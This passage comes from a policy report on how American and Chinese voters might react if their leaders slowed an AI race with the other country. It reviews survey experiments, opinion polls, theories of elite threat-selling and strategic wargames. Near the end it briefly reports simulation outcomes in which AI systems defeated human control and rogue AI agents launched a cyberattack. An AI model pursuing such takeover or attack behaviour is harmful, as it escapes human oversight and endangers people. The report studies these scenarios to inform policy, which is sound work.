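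The penalty may also combine two different complaints. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated them by adding a version in which the president makes the threat and carries it out. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 percent of respondents approve of a president who stays out, 52 percent of one who threatens and then fights, and 44 percent of one who threatens and then backs down. The empty threat lowers approval by 16 points. Eight of those points are a belligerence cost, the drop that occurs even when the president keeps his word, and the other eight are a penalty for inconsistency.

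Kertzer and Brutger found that Americans punish a president both for making a threat and for backing down from it, and concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency. Hawks mostly objected to the retreat and doves to the threat. A president who wants to hold back and has hawkish supporters should therefore decide to do so before making a threat. A president with dovish supporters loses some of them by making the threat and may not win them back by following through.

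Voters may have a third complaint, that a president who makes a threat and then drops it looks incompetent. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) criticises earlier experiments for not separating this reaction from concern for the nation's reputation. If voters are mainly judging competence, a leader who can explain the change of course should lose much less support.

### Do people enforce promises of restraint?

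An AI agreement would rest on promises to hold back, so it matters whether the public would punish a leader for breaking one. In *Type II Audience Costs* (2017), Kai Quek, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, studied a similar broken promise. The title refers to the support a leader loses by entering a conflict after promising not to fight. Quek found that respondents did punish the broken promise. He divides the lost support into a penalty for inconsistency and the disappearance of a "nonbelligerence dividend", the approval the leader had gained by being peaceful.

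In an experiment with Americans, *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) found that presidents lost support for abandoning a threat and, to a lesser degree, for abandoning a promise to stay out of a conflict. Takei and Paolino (2022), in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, repeated the experiment in July and August 2021 and again found a penalty for the empty threat, but none for the broken promise. American troops were leaving Afghanistan that summer, which might have affected the answers, but the earlier finding of a penalty for the broken promise now looks fragile.

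If the 2021 result is right, voters would do little to hold a leader to a promise of restraint, so legislators or foreign partners would have to enforce it.

### Reasons, substitutes and tough talk

Leaders can reduce the penalty for backing down by giving a good reason. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012), in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, described an American president who explained that new information had made intervention unwise. Respondents punished him less than a president who retreated without that explanation. A president in an AI race could similarly cite secret intelligence about a rival's laboratories.

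A leader who drops a threat can also take a milder action instead. In *Backing Up, Not Backing Down* (2019), Erik Lin-Greenberg found that Americans were more forgiving of a leader who did this than of one who did nothing. A president who dropped a threat to launch a crash AI programme might therefore limit the political damage by tightening chip controls. This would satisfy some hawks at home, but Beijing would hardly see it as restraint.

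Tough language can be popular even when no action follows, provided it is vague enough. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe 2019) reports two survey experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes, one using a hypothetical crisis and the other reminding respondents of recent events. Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of vague threats that were not carried out. They also approved more of present restraint when the government justified it by pointing to future success. A Chinese leader could fairly naturally use that argument for a slower AI programme, though it would alarm American officials, who would conclude that China was only waiting.

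Excuses do not always work. In an experiment in Taiwan, they did not reduce the penalty for backing down, perhaps because a concession to Beijing touches on Taiwan's survival. If so, excuses would be least useful where people think the stakes are highest. Their effect also depends on the kind of commitment. In *Reneging on Alliances*, Quek, Souva and Xu (2023) found that several excuses that work for abandoning a threat do not work for abandoning an ally, although respondents were more lenient when keeping the commitment would have been expensive. An agreement with a rival is somewhere in between, because it is a formal promise but few voters feel loyal to the rival.

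### Can China back down?

Outsiders often assume that nationalism leaves Chinese leaders little room for concessions, and Beijing encourages that belief. *Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston 2018) reports a 2015 survey experiment in China that tested this assumption. Respondents read about a hypothetical conflict with Japan in which the Chinese leader makes concessions. Every version except the baseline added a circumstance or a justification.

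Four of the additions raised approval above the baseline. In one, the leader promised to use economic sanctions instead of force, so that Japan would still be punished. In another, he appealed to the idea that China is peaceful by nature. In a third, he pointed out the harm a conflict would do to China's development. In the fourth, he accepted mediation by the United Nations, which meant deferring to an international body rather than to Japan.

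In the fifth version, the leader made the same concession under American military threats, so backing down meant submitting to a foreign power. Approval fell below the baseline, and it fell furthest among nationalists and hawks. Quek and Johnston conclude that if public opinion does constrain Chinese leaders, an American strategy of threatening worse consequences to force them to retreat could make it even harder for them to do so. Americans can react in the same way. In other survey experiments, foreign threats and attacks increased people's resolve when the added danger should have reduced it.

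Any reluctance among Chinese respondents to criticise their government would probably raise approval in every version of the story, so it can't easily explain why American threats lowered approval. The experiment is weaker evidence of how much public disapproval matters to the leadership in Beijing, because it measures opinion and not its political consequences.

The finding about development costs also has some support from Japan, where people who learned more about the military and economic costs of conflict with China were more opposed to hawkish policies. In *Managing the Costs of Backing Down*, Kohama, Quek and Tago (2024) used the real dispute between the two countries to study how a retreat affects a Japanese leader's reputation at home and abroad. Strategies that softened criticism at home also convinced Japanese respondents that their country's reputation had suffered less, but they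 generally did not help its reputation abroad. A leader who reassures voters that a concession was wise may therefore still look weak to the rival.

However, the rival can make it easier for a leader to back down. In *Untying Hands* (2022), Quek studied a leader who had publicly committed to standing firm. The public punished the leader less for backing down when the opponent made a counterthreat, offered reassurance, or appealed to shared norms. The counterthreat result seems to conflict with *Can China Back Down?*, where American threats made concessions harder. The threats in that study came from a third country rather than the opponent, but the apparent conflict is still a reason to prefer reassurance.

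Both governments may also try to present the same compromise as a victory. Koo and Quek (2024), in *Win-Win Deescalation*, tested this in China during the trade war with the United States. Some descriptions of a retreat persuaded Chinese respondents that China had won, which made retreating less damaging for their government. But the American government could undermine this effect by using the same language with its own public, even when the United States was the side backing down. Two leaders announcing an AI pause would therefore have to consider how their speeches sounded in the other country.

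The Chinese government also has ways of calming nationalism directly. Chan and Quek (2024), in *Managing Nationalism*, tested several of its persuasion methods and found that they made citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, though they didn't always change how people felt about the rival. The methods worked less well on highly patriotic citizens unless those citizens could clearly see that the government was trying to persuade them. One interpretation is that the most patriotic people will follow the leadership once they are sure what it wants.

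### Hawks and doves who make peace

The models described earlier predict that voters will trust a hawk's peace offer more than a dove's. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested this with a story set in 2027. In April and May 2017, a representative sample of 1,200 Americans read about a President Richards facing very tense relations with China, with the Arctic as the flashpoint. Versions of the story differed in his party and in whether he was a hawk or a dove. In half of them he withdraws troops and cancels military exercises in the Arctic, and in the rest he changes nothing.

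Mattes and Weeks (2018) found that a peace gesture was unpopular whether a hawk or a dove made it. Compared with leaving things alone, it raised disapproval by 12 percentage points for a hawk and 35 for a dove, a difference of 23 points. Each combination of reputation and policy had only about 300 respondents, so the margin of error on that difference is roughly 11 points either way. The hawk's advantage is very likely real, but its size is uncertain.

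Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the gesture, respondents punished both presidents, but the dove more heavily. If China responded with friendship, the hawk gained support but the dove still lost some. Respondents were more confident that a hawk's gesture served the national interest, consistent with the models' assumption, and they also saw a hawk who made peace as more moderate.

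This experiment measures how much the public punishes restraint more directly than the audience cost experiments do, because President Richards had not made a threat and then backed down. But he acted alone, without a treaty or inspections, and China had offered nothing first, so a negotiated exchange might be more popular.

A hawk may have more trouble than a dove convincing the other country that a concession is sincere. In two experiments in April and May 2021, about 4,600 Americans read that a Russian leader was closing military bases in the Arctic and might close more. They decided whether the United States should close some of its own. When the United States started stronger in the region and Russia closed a single base, about 30 percent wanted to reciprocate if the Russian leader was a hawk and about 46 percent if he was a dove. People thought the hawk less sincere, and closing more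 bases barely narrowed the gap. This supports Schultz's argument that a rival has more reason to cooperate with a dove.

The regional balance of power could matter even more than the leader's reputation. The table gives the share of respondents who wanted the United States to close bases in return.

| | Russia closes one base | Russia closes all but two |
|---|---|---|
| United States starts out stronger | 37% | 45% |
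| United States starts out weaker | 18% | 44% |

Few respondents wanted the United States to reciprocate Russian base closures if Russia would still be ahead. Once Russia had closed enough bases to lose its lead, support was about as high as when the United States had always been ahead. If people think about AI in a similar way, an American president could more easily win public support for a matching slowdown while American developers lead. A Chinese leader would find this harder. The American concession most likely to help him would be one large enough to close the gap, but American hawks would resist that concession most. This assumes that Chinese citizens would react as Americans did, which these experiments did not test.

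### How each side reads the other

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*, ran parallel experiments in China and the United States and found the kind of thinking that drives the security dilemma in both publics. Taking the rival's perspective, which might help if the dilemma feeds on misunderstanding, helped less than scholars had supposed. It could backfire when respondents felt that the rival threatened their identity or goals, perhaps because imagining an opponent's aims can make them more vivid but no more acceptable.

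Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is the Security Dilemma?*, tested four other remedies on both publics, in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, trade between the two countries, nuclear deterrence, or how each side's fear feeds the other's. None clearly reduced the sense of threat. A short survey prompt is a weak treatment compared with years of diplomacy, but the result suggests that a president could not quickly talk the public out of its suspicion of China.

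Costly signals may be harder to read than theorists assume. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), Quek ran controlled experiments in which one player could give something up to show determination. Determined players were more likely to do so, as the theory predicts, but their opponents gave way less often than these players expected. The experiments tested signals of toughness, but if the same is true of signals of restraint, a government that delays an expensive training run may think it has proved its good faith when its rival has hardly noticed the delay.

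In a later paper, *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021), Quek compared several ways of making a signal costly. Most improved credibility only when the costs were high. But what he calls reducible costs, which the sender incurs at the start but can recover later by behaving as promised, improved credibility even when they were low.

A government may also use public anger to show a rival that it can't give way. Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, asked 799 international affairs experts in nine places, including the United States, Japan, Taiwan and India, to assess a crisis between China and their own country. At first, both sides handled the crisis privately. The experts answered again after Beijing issued a public threat, led a wave of online outrage and allowed street demonstrations.

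After seeing the public's anger and the official threat, respondents thought China more likely to use force, impose economic punishment and refuse to back down. But their main reaction was to favour a tougher response from their own government. American experts had initially been the most confident that China would give way, and they were among those who changed their minds most. Experts who spoke Chinese felt more warmly towards China but recommended firmer policies, and the anger provoked them less. All respondents saw the same sequence of events, so the effect of the public's anger cannot be separated from that of the official threat.

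Ordinary citizens seem to react in much the same way. In Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, Chubb describes an earlier survey experiment on how people in the region interpret Chinese nationalism. Citizens took the anger less seriously than experts did as evidence of determination, but it also made them more willing to escalate. *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?* (Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 13,051 people in 11 countries around China, found that people who disliked China were more likely to think it would stand firm. Displays of resolve may therefore be most convincing to the people least interested in a compromise. In Putnam's model, a leader can win better terms by pointing to hawks at home, but these results suggest that doing so loudly can make foreign publics more hawkish.

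### From a military crisis to an AI race

These scenarios all concern territory, troops or trade. The closest experiment on AI is one by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, reported in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). In 2018 they surveyed 2,000 American adults, some of whom first read one of three short texts about competition with China, which stressed national interest, the dangers of an arms race, or common humanity. Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

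Most groups agreed about equally with both statements. Only the people who had read about the dangers of an arms race clearly preferred cooperation. The experiment is old, and it measured support for policies, not whether people would punish a leader. No well-known experiment seems to have asked respondents to judge a president or a Chinese leader who slows AI development, so we can only infer how much that decision would hurt either of them politically.

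The trade war resembles a long technological competition more closely than a military crisis does. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) describes three survey experiments in China, which found that American trade barriers reduced Chinese support for trade. Parallel experiments on technology cooperation had the same result. Respondents partly wanted to retaliate against the United States, but they also became less favourable to trade in general. American export controls could therefore make it harder for a Chinese leader to win public support for cooperation on AI, including cooperation unrelated to chips.

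*Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (Quek and Yeung, 2022) found that when both countries benefited from trade, respondents wanted their own to benefit more. They cared less about this when the other country was losing. If leaders advertise an AI agreement as good for both sides, people may ask which side gains more. Presenting it as protection against a common danger might partly avoid that comparison, although the experiment did not test this.

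The public can also become less hawkish during a long contest. *Harnessing the Masses*, a dissertation on Chinese opinion that includes experiments on the trade war, finds that citizens weigh the costs of a conflict and that their support for hawkish policies can shrink, which gives leaders a reason to back down.

The findings most likely to carry over to AI are that restraint is easier for a leader who has made no explicit threat and that foreign pressure can make a concession more humiliating, since neither depends much on the subject of the dispute. The hawk's advantage should also hold where voters are unsure whether the rival will cheat, and most would be unsure whether a rival was hiding a training run.

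The effect of a good excuse for slowing AI is less certain. A leader who backs down in a military crisis avoids a war that respondents can easily picture, while slowing AI avoids a danger that experts dispute and may reduce growth enough for voters to notice. But a delayed model is less visible than a surrendered island, and many people might never hear of it.

A bigger difference is that respondents in these experiments usually give their opinion within minutes, before opponents can reply. A pause in AI development would last for months, and critics could attack it again whenever a new Chinese model came out. Companies that were losing money could fund the attacks. A justification that works well in a survey might not persuade people during such a campaign, though a leader would also have more time to explain the policy and show that nothing terrible had happened.

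Respondents are also told the outcome. In the experiment by Mattes and Weeks, a hawkish leader's conciliatory gesture was unpopular at first and helped the leader only after respondents read that China had responded in a friendly way. During an AI pause, equally clear news might come slowly, so even a hawkish leader could lose support at first and face an election before the benefit arrived.

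## What publics want from the AI race and who calls for confrontation

In experiments, people judge invented leaders, but American pollsters have now asked about AI itself often enough to test the assumption that the public wants confrontation.

### Slower, but ahead of China

Two large polls followed soon after leading AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the one by AP-NORC, which the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago. Of the 2,140 adults it interviewed from 24 to 28 September, 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too fast and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 percent said "too fast", compared with 54 percent of Republicans.

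AP-NORC also asked what the government should care about. About eight in ten people called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers. About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China, which mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

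In the other poll, YouGov questioned 2,051 adults for CBS News from 16 to 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Opinions didn't closely follow party or age. People who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways.

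People can consistently want to slow AI development and to stay ahead of China. If both countries slowed down, the United States could keep its lead, and a large enough lead would let it slow down somewhat even if China didn't. But the two majorities may not be the same people. If, for example, 60 percent want to slow down and 60 percent want to go faster than China, as few as 20 percent might want both. Respondents who answer the two questions separately also don't have to choose between the two goals.

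### How the choice on offer changes the answer

In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, eight in ten favoured a careful approach to manage risks to the country, and two in ten favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But few people oppose being careful, and the question left out the possibility that caution might make the United States lose its lead. In another Fox News poll, six in ten voters said AI was coming into use too fast.

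Other pollsters have asked whether people want caution even if it slows AI development. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77 percent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right, even if that delayed breakthroughs. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, describe a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80 percent wanted to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 percent wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had no obvious reason to want that result, since the former Google chief Eric Schmidt founded it to strengthen American competitiveness.

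The downside presented in these two surveys was slower progress, not defeat by China. In April 2026, Change Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democratic campaigns, asked 2,702 registered voters the harder question of whether they preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. A majority did, according to Swartz (2026) in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, and more Republicans supported the rules than opposed them. In the firm's March 2025 survey, a majority had also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. Even the 2026 question is easier than the choice a president might face, because stricter rules need not mean slower development and China only "might" benefit. People could support stricter rules and still object to a pause that China had refused to join.

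Support for a ban also depends on the alternative offered. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for more cautious development, asked 1,007 likely voters about a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's. According to its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 63 percent chose the ban when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21 percent chose it over mandatory safety standards. The institute's wording may also have favored the standards, which it described as a way to prevent bioweapons and loss of control, while the unregulated option left users responsible for illegal activity.

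Surveys by RAND, a research organisation, and Pew Research Center probably found similar American views on the importance of leading in AI, but used different cutoffs to report them. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent rated its importance at 6 or more out of 10. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent called it extremely or very important and another 34 percent called it somewhat important, which makes 77 percent altogether. Neither survey covered what people would give up for the lead.

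| Poll | Question or choice | Answer | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow | Associated Press and NORC |
| CBS News, September 2026 | Slow down or stop | Slow down; very few would stop | CBS News |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful, or rapid to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% | Fox News |
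| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules, or develop as fast as possible | 80% to 9% | Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules even if China may take the lead | Majority for stricter rules | Change Research |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban on stronger AI, or no regulation | 63% to 17% | AI Policy Institute |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban on stronger AI, or mandatory standards | 21% to 66% | AI Policy Institute |
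| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Importance of US leadership | 43% extremely or very important | Pew Research Center |
| RAND, spring 2025 | Importance of US leadership, from 0 to 10 | 72% gave 6 or more | RAND, from its own income and donations |

### When pollsters mention China

Reminding people of China does make more of them want AI developed quickly. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group associated with the former House Speaker Newt Gingrich, asked the same question twice in a survey from 2024 or earlier. At first, 19 percent wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader, 33 percent did, though two-thirds still didn't. Some may have changed their answer because they sensed what the pollster wanted to hear.

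Many Americans already think their country is behind China in AI, although ChinaTalk's estimate puts it ahead. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 36 percent said China was more advanced in AI, 12 percent said the United States was, and a third weren't sure. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports that 15 percent were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in a decade. Kennedy had to persuade voters in 1960 that there was a missile gap, but a politician campaigning on an AI gap would find that many voters already believe there is one.

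That belief could make it harder to win public support for a joint slowdown. In the Arctic experiment by Mattes and Weeks, respondents were much less willing to match a Russian concession if Russia would still be ahead afterwards. A president who proposed matching Chinese restraint might therefore first have to explain that the United States was ahead, which would be awkward if the president had spent years warning that it was about to lose.

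International cooperation is also less popular than caution at home. In a Fox News poll of May 2026, 80 percent of voters put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, but only 51 percent wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while 49 percent preferred to act alone. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that six in ten Democrats favoured coordination and six in ten Republicans opposed it. The question didn't name China. When America's New Majority Project did, 74 percent said they wouldn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with limits on AI. These are doubts about facts, so a hawkish president or good verification might ease them.

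### Opinion since 2023

Most voters wanted slower AI development even before the executives' warnings. In 2023, 72 percent of voters wanted to slow it down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. In February 2026, 63 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The questions differ, so the lower 2026 figure doesn't show that people have become less worried.

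The parties may be moving apart, however. In a 2024 AI Policy Institute poll reported by TIME, 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach over being the first country with extremely powerful AI. Around the start of June 2026, YouGov (2026) still found only a small gap, with 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans saying AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, the gap in AP-NORC's poll was 22 points. An October poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post* found a similar divide on a different question, with 63 percent of Democrats but 47 percent of Republicans calling AI bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

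Different pollsters and questions could explain some of this. But President Trump had argued against a slowdown in September, and voters often adopt the positions of politicians they already support. If Republicans were following him, a Republican president who came to favour pacing might lead many of them to support it again. Public caution would then constrain leaders less than the polls suggest, because leaders partly create it.

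### What Chinese surveys can tell

In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the country's population. People can be enthusiastic about AI products and still want rules. When a Beijing research centre led by the AI scientist Zeng Yi polled 566 people online in April 2023, about nine in ten supported a safety and governance framework for every large model, but only about a quarter supported a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. The respondents to that poll were volunteers, so its figures are only a rough guide.

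In *How Hawkish Is the Chinese Public?* (2019), the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss examined five surveys of Chinese citizens, internet users and elites, and found their attitudes to foreign policy more hawkish than dovish. Younger people were more hawkish than older people, and internet users and elites were especially keen on military strength. Surveys by Tsinghua University have repeatedly found the United States among the countries that Chinese respondents like least. None of this shows that the Chinese public wants a race to superintelligence, which few Chinese politicians discuss in public.

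Fear may also shape what respondents say. Researchers have tried to measure this with list experiments. They give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, such as support for the government. Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.7, about 60 percent must agree with the sensitive one. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used this method in China in 2019 and found that direct questions overstated support for the regime by roughly 25 percentage points. Respondents who count carelessly can distort the results, and researchers still dispute the size of the gap.

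Questions about AI are less dangerous to answer than questions about the Communist Party, so the answers are probably less distorted. But censorship also affects what people know. Someone who has read for years that AI brings growth and that Washington wants to hold China back may sincerely repeat both claims. If Beijing changed its line on AI, many of the answers would probably change too, so Chinese polls are better evidence of what the public would accept from its leaders than of what it would demand.

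### Who promotes the race

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the 2023 poll seemed to reveal "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion", Vox reports. The most aggressive proposals since then have come from elites. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount. In the AI Policy Institute's poll that summer, only 23 percent of voters had wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over Beijing, according to TIME. Half preferred to use America's lead to stop any country from building such a system, through safety restrictions and testing.

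In 2018, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, and Stephen Cave warned that race rhetoric could be dangerous even if nobody was racing, because it discourages talks between rivals and makes safety look optional. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that claims of a US–China race to AGI went beyond the evidence about China and might bring about the race they described. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), which he wrote with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, treats technology companies and their leaders as power brokers between the two countries.

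*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri thinks this belief survives because companies want less oversight, politicians want a simple story, and the public is quick to see competition everywhere. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters warned that China would win without the ban, but it never became law. A year after the vote, the AI Policy Institute found that only 16 percent of voters, and 20 percent of Republicans, wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

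### Snyder's theory of coalitions that sell threats

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder offered a general explanation for this kind of gap. He asked why great powers such as imperial Germany and Japan expanded until they had provoked more enemies than they could defeat. He argued that a few well-organised groups each wanted one expensive policy and supported the others' policies in return.

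Suppose a country has ten equal groups, and three of them each want a different programme that is worth 5 to that group and costs all ten groups 1 each. Each programme would fail on its own, because nine groups would pay for it and get nothing. If the three groups win control of policy together, each gains 5 and pays 3, for a net gain of 2. The other seven lose 3 each. The country is 15 worse off, but the losses are spread among people who are harder to organise.

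A coalition like this can't tell the public that it is trading favours, so it claims that the country's security requires the whole package. Snyder called such claims strategic myths. Common ones are that one small defeat will lead to more, that whoever attacks first will win, and that a show of force will make opponents back down. In Germany before 1914, heavy industry wanted a battle fleet, which antagonised Britain, and landowners wanted grain tariffs, which antagonised Russia. German leaders then presented this hostility as a reason to arm. Some came to believe their own propaganda, while others had convinced the public so thoroughly that they couldn't retreat.

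An American version of this coalition is easy to imagine for AI, but its supposed members are badly divided. Developers want fewer rules, energy companies want contracts for data centres, arms makers want money for autonomous weapons, and all of them can cite the threat from China. The belief that a small lead in AI will grow into permanent dominance also resembles the myths in Snyder's book. But chipmakers want to sell to China and Anthropic wants to stop them, and some of the companies warning about China have also asked for a slowdown. Snyder expected democracies to correct their mistakes more easily than Germany did, because the people who suffer from those mistakes can vote and critics can attack the myths.

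Fareed Zakaria objected in 1992 that theories like Snyder's attribute policies to domestic disorder when states may adopt them simply because they have grown stronger. The theory is similarly limited in what it can prove about AI, because a company that profits from fear of China may still be right about China. Its claims have to be judged on the evidence.

### Why politicians may misjudge voters

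Politicians could also favour confrontation because they think voters do. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) asked thousands of American politicians to estimate opinion in their districts and compared the answers with surveys. Politicians from both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and on some issues Republicans were wrong by more than 20 percentage points. One likely reason is that conservative voters contacted Republican offices more often. Later research found a similar bias in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland.

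For *Misreading the Public* (1999), Steven Kull and I. M. Destler interviewed American officials, legislators and journalists. Most believed that the public wanted to withdraw from the world after the Cold War, but polls showed that it didn't. The mistake survived partly because few people base their vote on foreign policy, so politicians who misread opinion seldom lost an election over it. They overestimated support for isolation rather than toughness, but a false belief that voters want an AI race could survive for the same reason. No well-known study seems to have asked members of Congress to estimate what their constituents think about AI and China.

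Another possibility is that politicians understand voters quite well. Jeffrey Friedman argued in *The Commander-in-Chief Test* (2023) that people use foreign policy to judge a leader's character. They may disagree with a hawkish policy and still think the candidate who proposes it looks strong. A politician who has misread the public could learn from a good poll, but one who wants to look strong won't be moved by it and needs another way to look strong.

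### The rivalry is real

Advocates of the race can fairly reply that voters who rank competition with China below other goals, such as worker protection, can still care a good deal about it. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a similar ranking from a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, which represents artists whose jobs AI threatens. In the 2025 RAND survey, 72 percent of respondents rated their concern about Chinese leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. People who knew more about AI were no more or less worried, so the concern probably comes from their view of China rather than of the technology.

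American Compass' *Disfavored Nation* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 1,000 people, finds that Americans see China as a rival or adversary rather than an ally or potential partner. American Compass is a conservative think tank that wants tighter controls on chip exports. But the AI Policy Institute, which has different aims, found that 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats supported export controls on AI to adversaries. Many of them must also want safety rules, since about eight in ten in each party chose mandatory standards over no regulation.

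"Confrontation" covers policies that the public views very differently. Few people want a crash programme, but denying technology to China is popular. A president who slowed American development while tightening chip controls might look both careful and strong at home, but Beijing might then refuse to slow its own development.

A shock could also change how people rank their concerns. Americans worried much more about Soviet missiles after Sputnik than before it. If a Chinese company released a model clearly better than any American one, competition with China might not stay near the bottom of the list.

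### The midterms of November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) notes that candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concludes that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also finds that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favouring safety did well.

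The result is weak evidence that voters want to slow the race. A president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and the AI issues in the campaign were mostly local and economic. Voters also didn't clearly prefer the Democrats on AI. Labow reports that in September, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Campaign groups can also improve their win record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway.

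The elections are better evidence against the fear that supporting AI rules ends political careers. Leading the Future, the industry-backed campaign group, had plenty of money to argue that such rules would help China, and its side still did badly. But candidates were defending safety rules, which are popular even with Republicans. None of them had to defend a pause while a Chinese competitor was catching up.

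## Simulated AI races and crises

Polls and survey experiments measure what the public wants from leaders, while researchers use simulations to study what leaders might do. An expert playing a role, a volunteer playing for money, or a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) takes the leader's place. Organisers can run a simulation many times and change one feature, such as a deadline, to see whether decisions change. This can show which pressures matter under a given set of rules, but not how often real leaders would give in to them, because the players face no real election or war and the designers set the rewards for each choice. Most simulations also leave out the domestic audience.

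### Experts in role-playing games

In the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising, people play the US and Chinese governments and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years reported that players often negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them robust. They also reported that cybersecurity was crucial, that an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game, and that good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players with strong reasons to compete.

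These are mostly facilitators' impressions, so they don't show how often players cooperate. The players may also be unusual, since people who attend an exercise about AI risk probably take the risk more seriously than most officials do. They mainly play governments and companies, and nobody plays the voters.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, runs similar exercises. One player described two of them. In the first, a competent US administration that was very worried about AI led an international pause, and humans kept control. In the second, China had the worried and competent government, everyone else behaved roughly as players expected them to in reality, and the AI systems won easily. The player thought China had much less leverage than the United States. Two games are weak evidence that it matters which country tries to stop the race. The designers had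 made the American administration willing to pause, so the first game did not test whether a president could defend that choice at home.

RAND has run a larger series called Day After AGI, in which players act as the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security. A simulated national security adviser leads them through a crisis, and they recommend a response. By October 2025 the team had held 52 of these two-hour exercises, using nine scenarios, according to Girven, one of the researchers.

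RAND publishes the exercise results under the title *Infinite Potential*. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) cover four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) cover ten exercises, with 119 participants, about biological threats created with AI. Girven describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction. All the players are on the American side, so the exercises can show what advisers might recommend but not whether Beijing would reciprocate restraint. The players represent officials, who are part of a president's domestic audience, but no one plays voters or legislators.

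### An AI race played for money

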